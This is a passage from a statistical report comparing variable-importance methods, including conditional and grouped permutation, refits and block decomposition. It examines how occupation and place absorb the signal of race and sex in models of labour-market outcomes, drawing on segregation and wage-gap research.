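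Forming the groups is harder with many inputs. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (Zhu and Apley, 2025) describes a method that Strobl and colleagues proposed for random forests in 2008. The method first finds the inputs that correlate strongly with the one of interest. It then sorts the rows into bins, using the values at which each tree already splits those correlated inputs, and shuffles the input of interest only within each bin. Narrow bins prevent most unrealistic combinations, but when many inputs are correlated, the bins have to be wide to contain enough rows, and some unrealistic combinations return.

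### Drawing replacement values from a model

Another approach is to train a second model to predict the input from all the others, then use it to generate replacement values. For a yes-or-no input, Khan and colleagues estimate the probability of each value and draw one at random according to those probabilities. For someone from job A, this would give "man" 80% of the time. For a numeric input, they predict its value, shuffle the prediction errors across rows and add them back to the predictions. Both procedures work even when no two people match on every other input.

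Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion (2025), in *Conditional Feature Importance revisited*, prove that shuffling the errors gives realistic values in large samples if the errors are independent of the other inputs. Previous wages might violate this condition. If managers' wages vary more than clerks', some clerks will receive errors that only a manager could have.

The package *xplainfi* offers a fast method for numeric inputs that assumes a normal distribution and a slower one, based on random forests, that also handles categories. In a test in its documentation, two inputs have a correlation of 0.8 but only one affects the outcome, and the fast method correctly shows that the other adds nothing.

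Knockoffs, a related tool, are artificial inputs that imitate the correlations among the real ones but have no link of their own to the outcome. Borgonovo and colleagues applied restricted shuffling and knockoffs to the ten-input simulation by Hooker and Mentch and found that restricting the shuffling lowered the scores.

### Training again without the input

The most direct method is a leave-out refit. The analyst deletes the column, retrains the model and compares the two models' losses on held-out data. Lei and colleagues suggested this for any kind of model in 2018, and Williamson and colleagues later derived confidence intervals for it.

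In the two-occupation example, refitting the model without job raises the error by 0.0144, exactly half the increase from shuffling job within each sex. The refitted model predicts 64% for every man, whereas the original model still predicts 70% or 40% according to the shuffled job, which adds error.

Reyero Lobo and colleagues prove that this factor of two holds generally for squared error if the model and the replacement values become accurate with enough data. Hooker and Mentch had derived it for linear models. An analyst can remove the extra error by drawing many replacement jobs for each person and averaging the predictions. For a man, the average approaches 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.64, which is the refitted model's prediction. With n draws per person, the score is (1 + 1/n) times the increase in error from refitting without job.

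Under these conditions, the two methods rank inputs identically. The factor between them is different for other measures of loss. For example, shuffling job within each sex lowers the share of correct yes-or-no predictions by 9.6 percentage points, while refitting without job lowers it by 6.

The methods also differ in how well they identify an input that adds nothing. Reyero Lobo and colleagues show that conditional shuffling can identify such an input if either the model or the replacement values are accurate. For example, a model that splits only on job will give sex a score of zero even if the analyst chooses poor replacement values. A refit compares two separately trained models, whose errors may not cancel. In the paper's simulation with 50 correlated inputs, scores for inputs with no effect varied more with refitting than with conditional shuffling.

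The usual confidence intervals fail when a variable's true score is zero, as it is for a fully absorbed variable, so they are unreliable for testing whether a score differs from zero. The researchers suggest comparing the model's error on each row before and after the replacement, using a standard test for paired data. On breast-cancer records with an artificial irrelevant input added, this test still identified useful inputs, while tests based on widened confidence intervals identified none.

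### An absorbed variable still scores zero

Conditional importance can't recover an absorbed variable, even though it accounts for correlation, because it removes shared information by design. In the original example, sex scores zero, but so would a coin flip recorded for each participant, so a zero score doesn't distinguish an absorbed variable from an irrelevant one.

| | Job, original | Sex, original | Job, variant | Sex, variant |
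|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal importance | 0.0225 | 0.0081 | 0.0262 | 0.0121 |
| Leave-out refit | 0.0144 | 0 | 0.0144 | 0.00026 |
| Shuffling within groups | 0.0288 | 0 | 0.0288 | 0.00051 |
| Ordinary shuffling | 0.0450 | 0 | 0.0450 | 0.00080 |

Of these four scores, only marginal importance separates sex from the coin flip in the original example. Conditional importance is useful for checking whether sex carries any signal that the other inputs cannot absorb, as it does in the variant.

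A low conditional score also does not mean that the information is unimportant. Suppose the table held a second copy of the job column with 1% of its entries wrong. The correct column would then score only 0.0009, since the copy could nearly replace it, and the copy would score zero. Removing both columns together would still give a score of 0.0144.

"Conditional" means something different for SHAP values, where it refers to the version that accounts for the dependence between inputs. In a simulation in *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), one input has a true conditional Shapley score of 1.28, although its conditional importance, as defined in this report, would be zero.

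### How accurate the scores are with XGBoost

Khan and colleagues tested conditional replacement on XGBoost models with nine relevant inputs and 45 irrelevant ones. They generated one of the relevant inputs, X₁, partly from five of the others, which explained 48% to 93% of its variance. The table shows X₁'s average estimated score over 100 simulations.

| Variance of X₁ explained by other inputs | True conditional score | 1,000 training rows | 5,000 rows | 50,000 rows |
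|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48% | 8.00 | 3.71 | 6.43 | 7.99 |
| 78% | 2.06 | 0.68 | 1.26 | 1.97 |
| 93% | 0.53 | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.42 |

The estimates approach the true scores as the tables grow, but more slowly when X₁ depends heavily on the other inputs. With 1,000 rows and the strongest dependence, the estimate is less than a quarter of the true score. A low conditional score for race or sex may therefore mean only that the model had too little data to learn the effect.

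Ordinary permutation importance did worse. In an almost identical set-up with strong dependence, its true value was 8.00, but the estimate was 1.41 with 5,000 rows and 2.84 with 50,000. The researchers attribute the error to the model's predictions for unrealistic combinations of inputs, which stayed too close to the original predictions. Hooker and Mentch found that such combinations raised the scores of correlated inputs in random forests, so the estimate can be too high or too low. In principle, underestimation could also hide part of a demographic variable's effect.

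Boosted trees may not be the best tool for estimating these scores. In simulations by Yasenov and Adams-Cohen, tabular foundation models were better on average than established methods at ranking inputs by conditional importance, but often no better at identifying which inputs mattered.

### The case for ordinary permutation importance

Researchers often call ordinary permutation importance "marginal", because shuffling a column preserves its overall distribution. This is not the marginal importance defined above.

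Zhu and Apley argue that conditional scores can be "severely misleading" about a model. In their example, the prediction is a weighted sum of three inputs, each with variance 1. X₁ and X₂ have correlation ρ, and X₃ is independent of both. For an input with weight β, ordinary shuffling gives a score of 2β². Conditional shuffling gives X₁ and X₂ scores of 2β²(1 − ρ²), which fall to zero as ρ approaches 1.

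Suppose X₁ has a weight of 1, X₃ has a weight of 0.5, and ρ is 0.9. The conditional scores are 0.38 for X₁ and 0.50 for X₃, so X₃ ranks higher even though changing it by one unit moves the prediction half as far. The ordinary scores are 2 for X₁ and 0.5 for X₃. Zhu and Apley add that correlations can change. If someone later controls X₁ and X₂ separately, both will matter.

The algebra is right, but it counts against conditional importance only if the score is meant to show how strongly the prediction responds to each input. The conditional ranking is correct for an analyst deciding which input to stop collecting, because X₂ can largely replace X₁ but no other input can replace X₃. Zhu and Apley also left conditional scores out of their numerical experiments, so they give no evidence of how well those scores work in fitted models.

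Unrealistic combinations of inputs make ordinary permutation importance hard to estimate. Zhu and Apley propose a score based on accumulated local effects that aims to measure the same thing without using such combinations. They divide an input's range into short intervals. For the rows in each interval, they calculate how much the prediction changes when the input moves from one end of the interval to the other, with the other inputs fixed. They then add up these changes across the range to produce curves, and the variance of those curves is the score.

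They tested it on boosted trees with 10,000 rows and four inputs. The first two inputs contributed equally. The third contributed less and had a correlation of 0.9 with the second, and the fourth had no effect. The table gives the square roots of the scores for the first three, next to the values that the simulation's formula implies.

| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accumulated local effects, correct value | 1.63 | 1.63 | 1.15 |
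| Accumulated local effects, boosted trees | 1.65 | 1.56 | 1.17 |
| Ordinary permutation, correct value | 2.31 | 2.31 | 1.63 |
| Ordinary permutation, boosted trees | 2.29 | 2.04 | 1.77 |

Both methods ranked the inputs correctly, but permutation importance understated the gap between the second and third. The result comes from a single simulated table. Like permutation importance, the new score is zero for any input the model doesn't use, so sex would also score zero in the original example.

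### Decorrelated scores

Verdinelli and Wasserman (2024) raise a similar concern about refits with perfectly correlated inputs, since dropping either one does not increase prediction error. Their decorrelated score estimates how much the error would increase after a refit in a hypothetical population where the dropped input was independent of all the others. In the two-occupation example, each job in that population employs half of the men and half of the women. Removing job would increase the error by 0.0225 there, and removing sex would not increase it. In the variant, removing sex would increase the error by 0.0004.

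A simpler correction by Khan and colleagues uses R², the share of an input's variance that the other inputs explain. If the input has a linear effect, its conditional score equals its ordinary permutation score multiplied by 1 − R². Sex explains 36% of the variance in job, so job's ordinary score of 0.045 gives a conditional score of 0.045 × 0.64 = 0.0288. An analyst can also work backwards, estimating the conditional score and dividing it by 1 − R² to get the permutation importance. In simulations by Khan and colleagues, this came closer to the true value than ordinary shuffling did. But when R² is 0.93, the division multiplies any error in the conditional score by about 15.

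Fröhlich and colleagues remove the correlation while the model is being built. Before their random forest evaluates a split on an input, it gives more weight to rows where that input's value is unusual given the other inputs. In job A, a woman would have a weight of 2.5 and a man 0.625. After weighting, men and women have the same mix of jobs and the same 55% success rate, so splitting on sex does not improve the predictions, even at the top of a tree.

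They tested the method on tables with 100 inputs, in which two inputs had real effects and both correlated at 0.8 with a third that had none. They scored how well the importance rankings separated the two real effects from everything else, with 1 as perfect. For inputs with three possible values, the method raised this score from 0.417 to 0.999 with 5,000 rows, but left it at 0.417 with 500. For continuous inputs, it raised the score from 0.417 to 0.656 with 5,000 rows. Predictions for new rows were about as accurate as before, but none of the tests used boosted trees.

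Decorrelated scores suit questions about direct effects, such as whether the model would treat a man and a woman in the same job differently. They don't recover absorbed variables. Fröhlich and colleagues give an example in which two yes-or-no inputs have exactly the same overlap as job and sex do here, and they label the absorbed input "noise".

### When few people overlap

Every method in this section depends on people whose combination of inputs is unusual, such as women in job A. The two-occupation example has 200 such women, which is plenty. If 99% of the men came from job A and 99% of the women from job B, the comparison within job A would depend on only ten women. The standard error of their success rate would be about 15 percentage points, which is too large to detect a four-point gap.

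Fröhlich and colleagues measure this problem with the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², where w is each row's weight. After job and sex are decorrelated, the 2,000 people in the original example are equivalent to 1,280 equally weighted people. With 99% segregation, they would be equivalent to only 79. In their experiments, the researchers limited the weights to keep the effective size above a quarter of the actual size, but this leaves some of the correlation in place.

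Thin overlap also lowers the true conditional score. For a yes-or-no input, Khan and colleagues show that conditional shuffling measures

2 × average of p(1 − p) × gap²

where p is the share of people in one of the two groups among those who match on all other inputs, and the gap is the difference in average outcome between the groups. In the variant, p(1 − p) is 0.16, and the score for sex is about 0.0005. With 99% segregation, the same four-point gap would score only 0.00003. An occupation held entirely by one group would contribute nothing, whatever might happen to a newcomer from the other group.

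The retraining records are likely to have this problem. Dividing the 45,994 held-out records by occupation and state alone would create about 29,000 cells, averaging fewer than two records each. Many cells would be empty or contain people of only one race. Dividing by local workforce board would make the cells even smaller. A model that predicts race from occupation and place can avoid exact matching by learning from similar cells, but this requires assumptions about which cells are similar.

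Khan and colleagues recommend checking overlap by predicting the variable from the other inputs. If R² is close to 1, a low conditional score is weak evidence that the gap within occupations and places is small.

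## Grouped permutation and correlation clustering

Conditional importance measures each input separately, so it leaves out the information that correlated inputs share. An analyst can instead score correlated inputs as a group by shuffling or removing them together, so that no input in the group can substitute for another.

### Shuffling a group together

Gregorutti, Michel and Saint-Pierre (2014), in *Grouped variable importance with random forests*, define the permutation importance of a group (GPI) in the same way as for a single input, except that all the group's values in an altered row come from one other row, chosen at random. This preserves the real combinations of values within the group. In the retraining records, shuffling state and local workforce board together would keep every board in its own state, but it could still pair a board with another board's unemployment rate unless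 the group also included the board-level statistics.

Suppose the two-occupation example had two identical job columns and the model split the weight equally between them. Shuffling one column would raise the average squared error by 0.011. Shuffling both together would raise it by 0.045, the same as shuffling a single job column that had all the weight.

The difference is much larger in big groups. If 20 inputs each have a correlation of 0.6 with the outcome and 0.8 with one another, the formula from Gregorutti and colleagues for correlated inputs gives individual scores that add up to 0.055 and a group score of 0.89.

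A grouped score measures how much the model relies on the group, which may be more than the group adds to its performance. Sadeghi and Karami (2026), in *Feature redundancy, redshift, and class-prior effects in SDSS-WISE photometric classification*, trained models to distinguish galaxies, quasars and stars. Shuffling three near-duplicate measures of apparent size one at a time lowered the F₁ score, a measure of classification performance, by a total of 0.0007. Shuffling them together lowered it by 0.0021, and by 0.1422 in a model without redshift, the strongest input. But adding engineered size measures to the raw inputs of a model without redshift slightly lowered its F₁ score, because the raw inputs already included the object's radius.

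### Refitting with and without a group

*Grouped Feature Importance and Combined Features Effect Plot* (Au, Herbinger and colleagues, 2021) describes two ways to measure the importance of a group of features by refitting the model. The first retrains the full model without the group and measures how much the error rises. The second trains a model on the group alone and measures how much it improves on predicting the average for everyone.

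The methods were compared on simulated data with three groups of ten inputs. Group 1 carried a strong signal, group 2 was a near copy of group 1, and group 3 carried a separate signal with half the weight.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grouped permutation | 2.64 | 2.57 | 1.75 |
| Refit without the group | −0.01 | 0.00 | 1.01 |
| Refit with only the group | 3.93 | 3.93 | 0.58 |

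Refitting the model without each group in turn suggests that only group 3 matters. Refitting it with one group at a time shows that groups 1 and 2 are each far more informative than group 3, although the figure for group 3 is imprecise, with a standard deviation of 1.01 across the ten test folds.

Grouping removes masking within a group but not between groups. If an analyst put race, sex and age in one group and occupation and place in another, the demographic group could still score close to zero because occupation and place would compensate for it.

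### Shapley values for groups

Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas (2021), in *groupShapley*, apply the Shapley formula to groups of inputs, revealing a whole group at each step instead of a single input. This is much faster, since sorting 50 inputs into five groups cuts the number of terms by a factor of more than 10¹³. They suggest grouping the zero-or-one columns made from one categorical variable, which would give occupation a single score however many codes it has.

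Grouping can change the scores of inputs outside the group. In the two-occupation example, the SHAP version that accounts for dependence gives sex a score of 0.045, because sex comes before job in half of the orders. With two identical job columns, sex comes before both in only a third of the orders, so its score falls to 0.03. With nine identical job columns, it falls to 0.009. Grouping the job columns restores it to 0.045. The retraining model's many overlapping place columns could lower the score for race in a similar way.

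A group's Shapley value equals the sum of its features' Shapley values if the groups are independent and the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each group. In simulations by Jullum and colleagues, this equality held approximately when features were strongly correlated within groups, but it could fail when the correlation was strong between groups.

### Why a group's score is not the sum of its members' scores

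For permutation importance, Gregorutti and colleagues prove that a group's score equals the sum of its members' scores when the model adds up separate effects and the members are independent. If two inputs in an additive model are correlated, the group's score is

GPI = PI(1) + PI(2) + 4 × the covariance of their contributions to the prediction

The last term can be positive or negative, as three versions of the two-occupation example show:

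| | Job | Sex | Sum | Job and sex together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.0450 | 0 | 0.0450 | 0.0450 |
| Men four points better in each job | 0.0450 | 0.0008 | 0.0458 | 0.0530 |
| Women five points better in each job | 0.0450 | 0.0013 | 0.0463 | 0.0373 |

Shuffling job and sex together produces larger errors when men do better within each job, because most men then have both advantages and most women have neither. If women do better within each job, the two effects partly cancel for most people, and the pair gets a lower importance score than job alone.

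A group can score lower than any of its members. Bosschieter, França and colleagues (2025), in *The Most Important Features in Generalized Additive Models*, score a group by adding up its members' contributions to each prediction and averaging the absolute values of the totals. In one simulation, x was a random number from 0 to 10, z was x plus a random number between −2 and 2, and the outcome was positive when x was greater than z. High values of x raised the prediction and high values of z lowered it. Since x and z were nearly equal in every row, their contributions almost cancelled, and the pair scored lower than either input alone.

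That low score is misleading, because x and z together determine the outcome completely. The score measures how far a group moves the predictions, but small movements in the right direction can be enough to predict well. A model refitted without x and z would have no information from which to predict the outcome.

Interactions also keep the individual scores from adding up to the group's score. In the example where participants succeed only if their course matches their job, shuffling either input makes half the predictions wrong, and so does shuffling both. Each input therefore scores 0.5, but the pair also scores 0.5 rather than 1.

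Gregorutti and colleagues divide a group's score by the number of inputs in it, so the smaller of two equally important groups ranks higher. This can mislead. In a simulation by Au and colleagues, one group had six inputs, two of them useful, and another had two inputs, one of them useful. The larger group was about twice as important, but dividing by size would rank it lower. The division makes little sense for occupation stored as 582 zero-or-one columns, because it would divide the score of a single variable by 582.

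### Clustering inputs by correlation

It is often not obvious which inputs belong together, but correlation clustering can find groups from the data. A scikit-learn example applies this method to breast-cancer records, where shuffling any one of the 30 inputs lowers a random forest's accuracy on the training rows by at most 0.012.

The example computes Spearman's correlation ρ, which compares the order of values rather than their size, for every pair of inputs. It converts each correlation into a distance, 1 − |ρ|, so correlations of −0.9 and 0.9 give the same distance. Ward's method then builds a tree of clusters. It starts with each input in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two clusters whose union adds least to the spread within clusters. The height of each merge in the tree shows how far apart the two clusters were.

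The analyst forms groups by cutting the clustering tree at a chosen height and keeping the clusters formed below it. The scikit-learn example cuts at a height of 1, chosen by looking at the tree, and keeps the first-listed input from each cluster. A new forest trained on those inputs still classifies about 97% of cases correctly. The other inputs were therefore replaceable, though they may be as closely related to cancer as the ones kept.

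An analyst who wants to keep every input can instead shuffle each cluster of correlated inputs as a group. *Auditing automated research assessment* (2026) describes doing this both to score the clusters and to create shuffled copies for comparison. The copies show how high a cluster of that size could score by chance.

### How the cut changes the answer

Suppose the distances between four inputs are as follows:

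| | Sex | Workforce board | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Sex | – | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Workforce board | – | – | 0.50 |

For simplicity, let the distance between two clusters be the average distance between their members. Occupation and sex merge at 0.40, board and race at 0.50, and the two pairs at 0.85. The groups then depend on the cut:

| Height of cut | Clusters |
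|---|---|
| 0.30 | Occupation; sex; board; race |
| 0.45 | Occupation and sex; board; race |
| 0.60 | Occupation and sex; board and race |
| 0.90 | All four together |

With the same model and data, cutting the clustering at 0.45 gives race its own score, which may be close to zero, while cutting it at 0.60 groups race with the workforce board, and their shared score may be high.

Analysts have several rules for choosing the cut. *Feature-Based Explainability of Transformer Scoring Models* (2026), on automated essay marking, tried three to ten clusters and looked for the point where adding more barely improved a regression. *An Explainable Neural Radiomic Sequence Model with Spatiotemporal Continuity* (2025), on lung scans, chose the cut that gave the most compact and well-separated clusters, 38 in all. These rules are sensible for simplifying a model, but they don't help decide whether race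 should be scored with place or by itself.

*Hierarchical Variable Importance with Statistical Control for Medical Data-Based Prediction* (2025) tests groups at several levels of the clustering tree rather than relying on a single cut. A simpler precaution is to choose the groups in advance to suit the question. A study of absorption would keep demographic variables in separate groups from occupation and place, however strongly they correlate.

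### Measuring association between categories

Occupation, race and workforce board have no natural order, so clustering them requires a measure such as Cramér's V:

V = √[χ² / (n(k − 1))]

- χ² is the chi-squared statistic for the table of counts.
- n is the number of people.
- k is the number of categories in whichever variable has fewer.

Mutual information is an alternative that also needs no order. Both work for variables with hundreds of categories, but chance inflates them. If two variables are unrelated, the expected χ² is roughly (r − 1)(k − 1), where r is the number of categories in the variable with more. Chance alone therefore gives a V of about √[(r − 1)/n]. For a column of random codes with 582 categories, that is:

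| Number of people | V expected by chance |
|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.54 |
| 5,000 | 0.34 |
| 45,994 | 0.11 |

With 2,000 people, two unrelated yes-or-no columns would have a Cramér's V of only about 0.02. In a small table, occupation can look close to every other categorical column, so clustering may group it with unrelated inputs.

Mutual information is inflated by about (r − 1)(k − 1)/(2n ln 2) bits. With 45,994 people, 582 random codes would seem to carry 0.064 bits about race but only 0.018 bits about sex, because sex has fewer categories in the retraining records. An analyst can correct either measure by subtracting the amount expected by chance, or by shuffling the occupation column many times and comparing the real figure with the shuffled ones.

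Cramér's V also doesn't show when redundancy runs in only one direction. Workforce board and state have a V of exactly 1 and a distance of zero, but keeping state and dropping board would lose information, because board determines state and state only narrows down the board. Dividing the mutual information by the entropy of each variable in turn shows this asymmetry.

### What clusters hide

If occupation and race fall into one cluster and the analyst keeps only occupation, race no longer has an importance score. Unchanged accuracy would show that race adds little to prediction once the other inputs are known, but it would not show whether race had any association with the outcome for occupation to absorb.

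The rule for choosing each cluster's representative can also decide the result in advance. The lung-scan study keeps the input from each cluster that correlates most strongly with the outcome. In the two-occupation example, job has a correlation of 0.30 with success and sex has 0.18, so this rule would always drop sex.

Shuffling the whole cluster has a different drawback because the score doesn't show which features contributed to it. Job and sex together score 0.045, but job and a coin flip would score the same. Jullum and colleagues give a real example from 10,302 car-insurance records, where a group called "Personal Information" contains gender, age, income and job category, and its contribution for a driver could come from any of them. Likewise, if a cluster contains both occupation and race because they are correlated, its score covers the information they share without showing how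 much each would supply alone.

### Fitting the blocks separately and together

The most direct way to measure absorption is to train three models on the same rows. One uses only the demographic block (race, sex and age), one uses only the occupation and place block, and one uses both. For each model, let v be the reduction in average squared error compared with predicting the overall average for everyone. Then, with D for the demographic block and O for occupation and place:

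- D's own part = v(D and O) − v(O)
- O's own part = v(D and O) − v(D)
- Shared part = v(D) + v(O) − v(D and O)

Each block's own part is the result of refitting the model without that block. The shared part is the signal that these refits treat as redundant, as *Disentangled Feature Importance* (2025) notes.

In the two-occupation example, each block has one input:

| | Sex alone | Job alone | Both | Sex's own part | Job's own part | Shared part |
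|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.0081 | 0.0225 | 0.0225 | 0 | 0.0144 | 0.0081 |
| Men four points better in each job | 0.0121 | 0.0262 | 0.0265 | 0.0003 | 0.0144 | 0.0118 |
| Women five points better in each job | 0.0042 | 0.0182 | 0.0186 | 0.0004 | 0.0144 | 0.0038 |
| Women 18 points better in each job | 0 | 0.0092 | 0.0144 | 0.0052 | 0.0144 | −0.0052 |

In the original example, job also explains everything that sex explains, so it has fully absorbed sex. A coin flip would explain nothing on its own and share nothing with job. The split therefore distinguishes an absorbed variable from an irrelevant one, which conditional importance could not do.

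When men do four points better than women within jobs, about 98% of what sex explains is shared. The figure is still 91% when women do five points better.

Applying the Shapley rule to these reductions in error gives each block its own part plus half of the shared part, an equal split that is only a convention. In the original example, sex gets 0.0041 and job gets 0.0185.

Other inputs, such as education and employment status, must be in all the models or in none. If they are in all of them, the baseline should be a model that uses only those inputs, and the split then covers only what the two blocks add to that baseline. Education might already have absorbed part of the demographic signal, so the comparison is worth running both with and without these inputs, despite the extra training.

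### When the shared part is negative

The shared part is negative when two blocks together explain more than the sum of what each explains alone. In the last row of the table, women's advantage within jobs exactly cancels their disadvantage from working mostly in job B, so sex explains nothing until job is known. An interaction can also make the shared part negative. In the example of courses that must match jobs, neither input explains anything alone and together they explain 0.25, so the shared part is −0.25.

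Two inputs can overlap even when their shared part is zero, because an interaction between them can cancel out the overlap. *Disentangling Interactions and Dependencies in Feature Attribution* (König, Günther and von Luxburg, 2024) gives an example with two interacting inputs that have a correlation of 0.5. Each explains half the variance alone and together they explain all of it, just as two independent inputs could.

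They separate the two with a fourth model, which uses both blocks but allows no interactions between them. In XGBoost, an analyst can impose this by forbidding any branch of a tree from using inputs from both blocks. Any gain of the unrestricted model over the fourth is due to interaction. Adding that gain to the shared part leaves the effect of dependence between the blocks. For courses and jobs, this is −0.25 + 0.25 = 0, as it should be, because course and job are independent. For the last row of the table, it remains −0.0052 because that case has no interaction, only effects in opposite directions.

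The method extends commonality analysis, an older technique for linear regression, to models with nonlinear effects and interactions. If occupation and place are separate blocks, an analyst can also compare how much each overlaps with race. *Assessing high-order effects in feature importance via predictability decomposition* (2024) splits an input's importance into unique, redundant and synergistic parts and identifies the other inputs responsible for the overlap.

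### Attaching uncertainty to each part

Each part is an average over held-out rows, so it has an ordinary standard error. For the shared part, the analyst computes four squared errors for every person: one for the overall average, one for each single-block model and one for the model with both blocks. The person's value is

error of the average − error of D − error of O + error of both

The shared part is the mean of these values, and its standard error is their standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of people. The same method works for an own part, using the difference between two models' errors.

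Here are the results for the two-occupation example, assuming the models have learned the success rates exactly:

| | Value | Standard error, 2,000 people | Standard error, 45,994 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared part, original | 0.0081 | 0.0020 | 0.0004 |
| Sex's own part, men four points better | 0.00026 | 0.00034 | 0.00007 |

A held-out sample of 2,000 is enough to detect the shared part but not the four-point gap within jobs. A sample as large as the retraining study's could detect both, at least when there are only two jobs.

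These standard errors account only for which people were held out. Sadeghi and Karami calculated similar intervals, less than 0.002 wide, from 547,847 test objects. They still treated differences below about 0.003 as only indicative, because a different training seed or data split could change the results. An analyst should therefore repeat the whole procedure with new seeds and splits. People served by the same workforce board may also have similar outcomes for local reasons, in which case resampling whole boards gives more realistic intervals than resampling individuals.

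Noise can push an estimated own part below zero. Keeping these negative values avoids biasing the average over repeated runs upward. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) also keeps negative values in a similar decomposition.

With 45,994 people, a 95% interval for sex's own part in the table runs from about 0.00012 to 0.00040. Given the mix of men and women in each job, that corresponds to a gap of 2.7 to 5 percentage points between men and women in the same job, which is much easier to judge than a change in squared error.

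## How much occupation and place reveal about race, sex and age

Occupation and place can absorb the signal from a demographic variable only if they carry information about it. In the United States, occupation predicts sex fairly well, and neighbourhood predicts race fairly well. Neither is likely to predict age well, which inputs such as years of experience reveal more directly.

### Segregation by occupation and neighbourhood

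The usual measure of segregation is the index of dissimilarity. For two groups spread over a set of occupations or neighbourhoods, it is

D = ½ Σ |aᵢ − bᵢ|

where aᵢ is the share of the first group in category i and bᵢ is the share of the second. D is 0 if both groups have the same distribution and 1 if they never share a category. In the two-occupation example, the shares of men and women differ by 0.6 in each job, so D is ½ (0.6 + 0.6) = 0.6.

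If the two groups are the same size, the best guess of a person's group from their category is right (1 + D)/2 of the time, where D is the index. In the example, this is 80%.

Real American occupations are somewhat less segregated by sex. *Trends in Occupational Segregation by Gender 1970–2009* (Blau, Brummund and Liu, 2013) puts the index at about 0.64 in 1970 and 0.51 in 2009. *Progress toward gender equality in the United States has slowed or stalled* (England, Levine and Mishel, 2020) reports 0.60 for 1970 and 0.42 for 2018. The levels differ partly because the index depends on how finely the researchers divide occupations and which workers they include. If there were as many women as men, an analyst could guess workers' sex from their occupation correctly 71% of the time with an index of 0.42, and 76% of the time with an index of 0.51.

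Occupations are less divided by race than by sex, but neighbourhoods are strongly divided by race. In *The Persistence of Segregation in the Metropolis*, Logan and Stults (2021) used the 2020 census to compare small areas within each metropolitan region. The average dissimilarity index was about 0.55 between Black and white residents and about 0.45 between Hispanic and white residents. A local workforce board usually covers a much larger area, so knowing a person's board reveals less about their race than knowing their home address would.

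### Inferring race from surname and address

Researchers and regulators often have to estimate race from other information, so there is direct evidence of how accurate such estimates are. Their standard method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). *Statistical Assessments of Representational Reforms* (2026) uses a version of it to study voting in Los Angeles because California, like most states, doesn't record race when people register to vote.

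BISG starts with the racial make-up of a person's neighbourhood and adjusts it according to how common their surname is in each group:

P(race | surname, place) ∝ P(race | place) × P(surname | race)

Suppose a neighbourhood is 70% white and 30% Black, and a surname belongs to 1 in 1,000 white Americans and 4 in 1,000 Black Americans. Per 1,000 residents, we would expect 0.7 white people and 1.2 Black people with that surname, so someone with the surname has a 63% chance of being Black. In a neighbourhood that is 95% white and 5% Black, the chance is 17%.

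The retraining records contain no surnames, but occupation could replace them in this calculation. An occupation four times as common among Black workers as among white workers would also raise the estimate from 30% to 63%. Two inputs that each predict race weakly can therefore predict it much better together.

The formula assumes that surname and place are unrelated among people of the same race. Greengard and Gelman (2023) point out in *An improved BISG for inferring race from surname and geolocation* that this is often false. For example, Asian residents of Fort Lee, New Jersey, are much more likely to have Korean surnames than Asian residents of Manhattan, across the river, where Chinese surnames are more common.

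They measured the resulting errors on voter files from Florida and North Carolina, where voters report their own race, using the county as the place. In 2020, BISG's mean absolute error was 10% in Florida and 7% in North Carolina. A correction that also used the number of voters with each surname in each county reduced these figures to 4% and 3%. Relative errors were largest for small groups. Even with exact population figures for the voters themselves, BISG underestimated the number of Hispanic voters in 88% of Florida's counties, and by at least 25% in nearly half of all counties in the state.

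Boosted trees may recover more than these errors suggest, because they don't assume that occupation and place are unrelated within each race. With enough rows, they can learn that an occupation is a guide to race in one area but not in another, though rare combinations of occupation and place have too few rows for this.

### Absorption in wages

Occupation accounts for much of the well-studied pay gap between men and women. *The Gender Wage Gap* (Blau and Kahn, 2017) analysed the hourly wages of full-time American workers in 2010.

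| Characteristics held equal | Women's hourly wage as a share of men's |
|---|---|
| None | 79.3% |
| Education, experience, region and race | 82.1% |
| The same, plus occupation, industry and union membership | 91.6% |

Education and experience explain little of the gap, because by 2010 women had slightly more education than men and almost as much experience. Occupation accounts for about 33% of it and industry for about 18%. About 38% remains unexplained after all the adjustments.

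The overall gap has not closed since then. In 2024, women who worked full-time all year had median annual earnings of about 81% of men's, according to the Census Bureau, although this is a different measure from an average hourly wage.

An importance score based on squared error would make the remaining gap look smaller than it is. The gap in log wages falls from 0.23 to 0.09, which leaves 38% of it, but the score would fall by about 86% because it depends on the square of the gap.

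Some labour-market outcomes have no demographic gap for other inputs to absorb. Michaelides and Mueser (2010), in *The Role of Industry and Occupation in U.S. Unemployment Differentials*, found that by 1992 women had the same unemployment rate as men. In a model of unemployment with data like these, sex could rank low even if occupation absorbed none of its signal.

### Whether to hold occupation fixed

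Economists disagree about what the adjusted figure of 91.6% means. One argument for comparing people in the same occupation is that the raw gap includes differences between, for example, surgeons and receptionists, whose pay would differ whatever their sex. If the question is whether employers pay men and women equally for the same work, the comparison has to hold occupation fixed.

Occupation may itself result from unequal treatment. If an employer refuses to promote women to management, they stay in lower-paid jobs, and comparing pay within each job doesn't reveal this. Occupation is then a mediator, and holding it fixed removes part of the effect under study. The unexplained part of the pay gap may reflect both discrimination and differences missing from the data. Blau and Kahn accept both points, which is one reason they report the gap with and without occupation.

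*Mitigating Included- and Omitted-Variable Bias in Estimates of Disparate Impact* (2018) names the two errors. Omitted-variable bias comes from leaving out a legitimate reason for a difference, and included-variable bias comes from adjusting for something that is correlated with race but is not a legitimate reason for the difference. The paper studies police decisions to frisk pedestrians. To address both errors, it adjusts only for each person's estimated risk, rather than for everything the police recorded before the frisk.

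That solution works less well for wages, or for the success of a retraining programme. Risk is a widely accepted reason for a frisk, but there is no similar agreement about whether a person's previous occupation justifies a worse result. People can accept the same wage data and calculations yet disagree about whether the half of the gap credited to occupation and industry needs a remedy, and importance scores cannot settle that disagreement.

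### Dropping a variable shifts weight to its proxies

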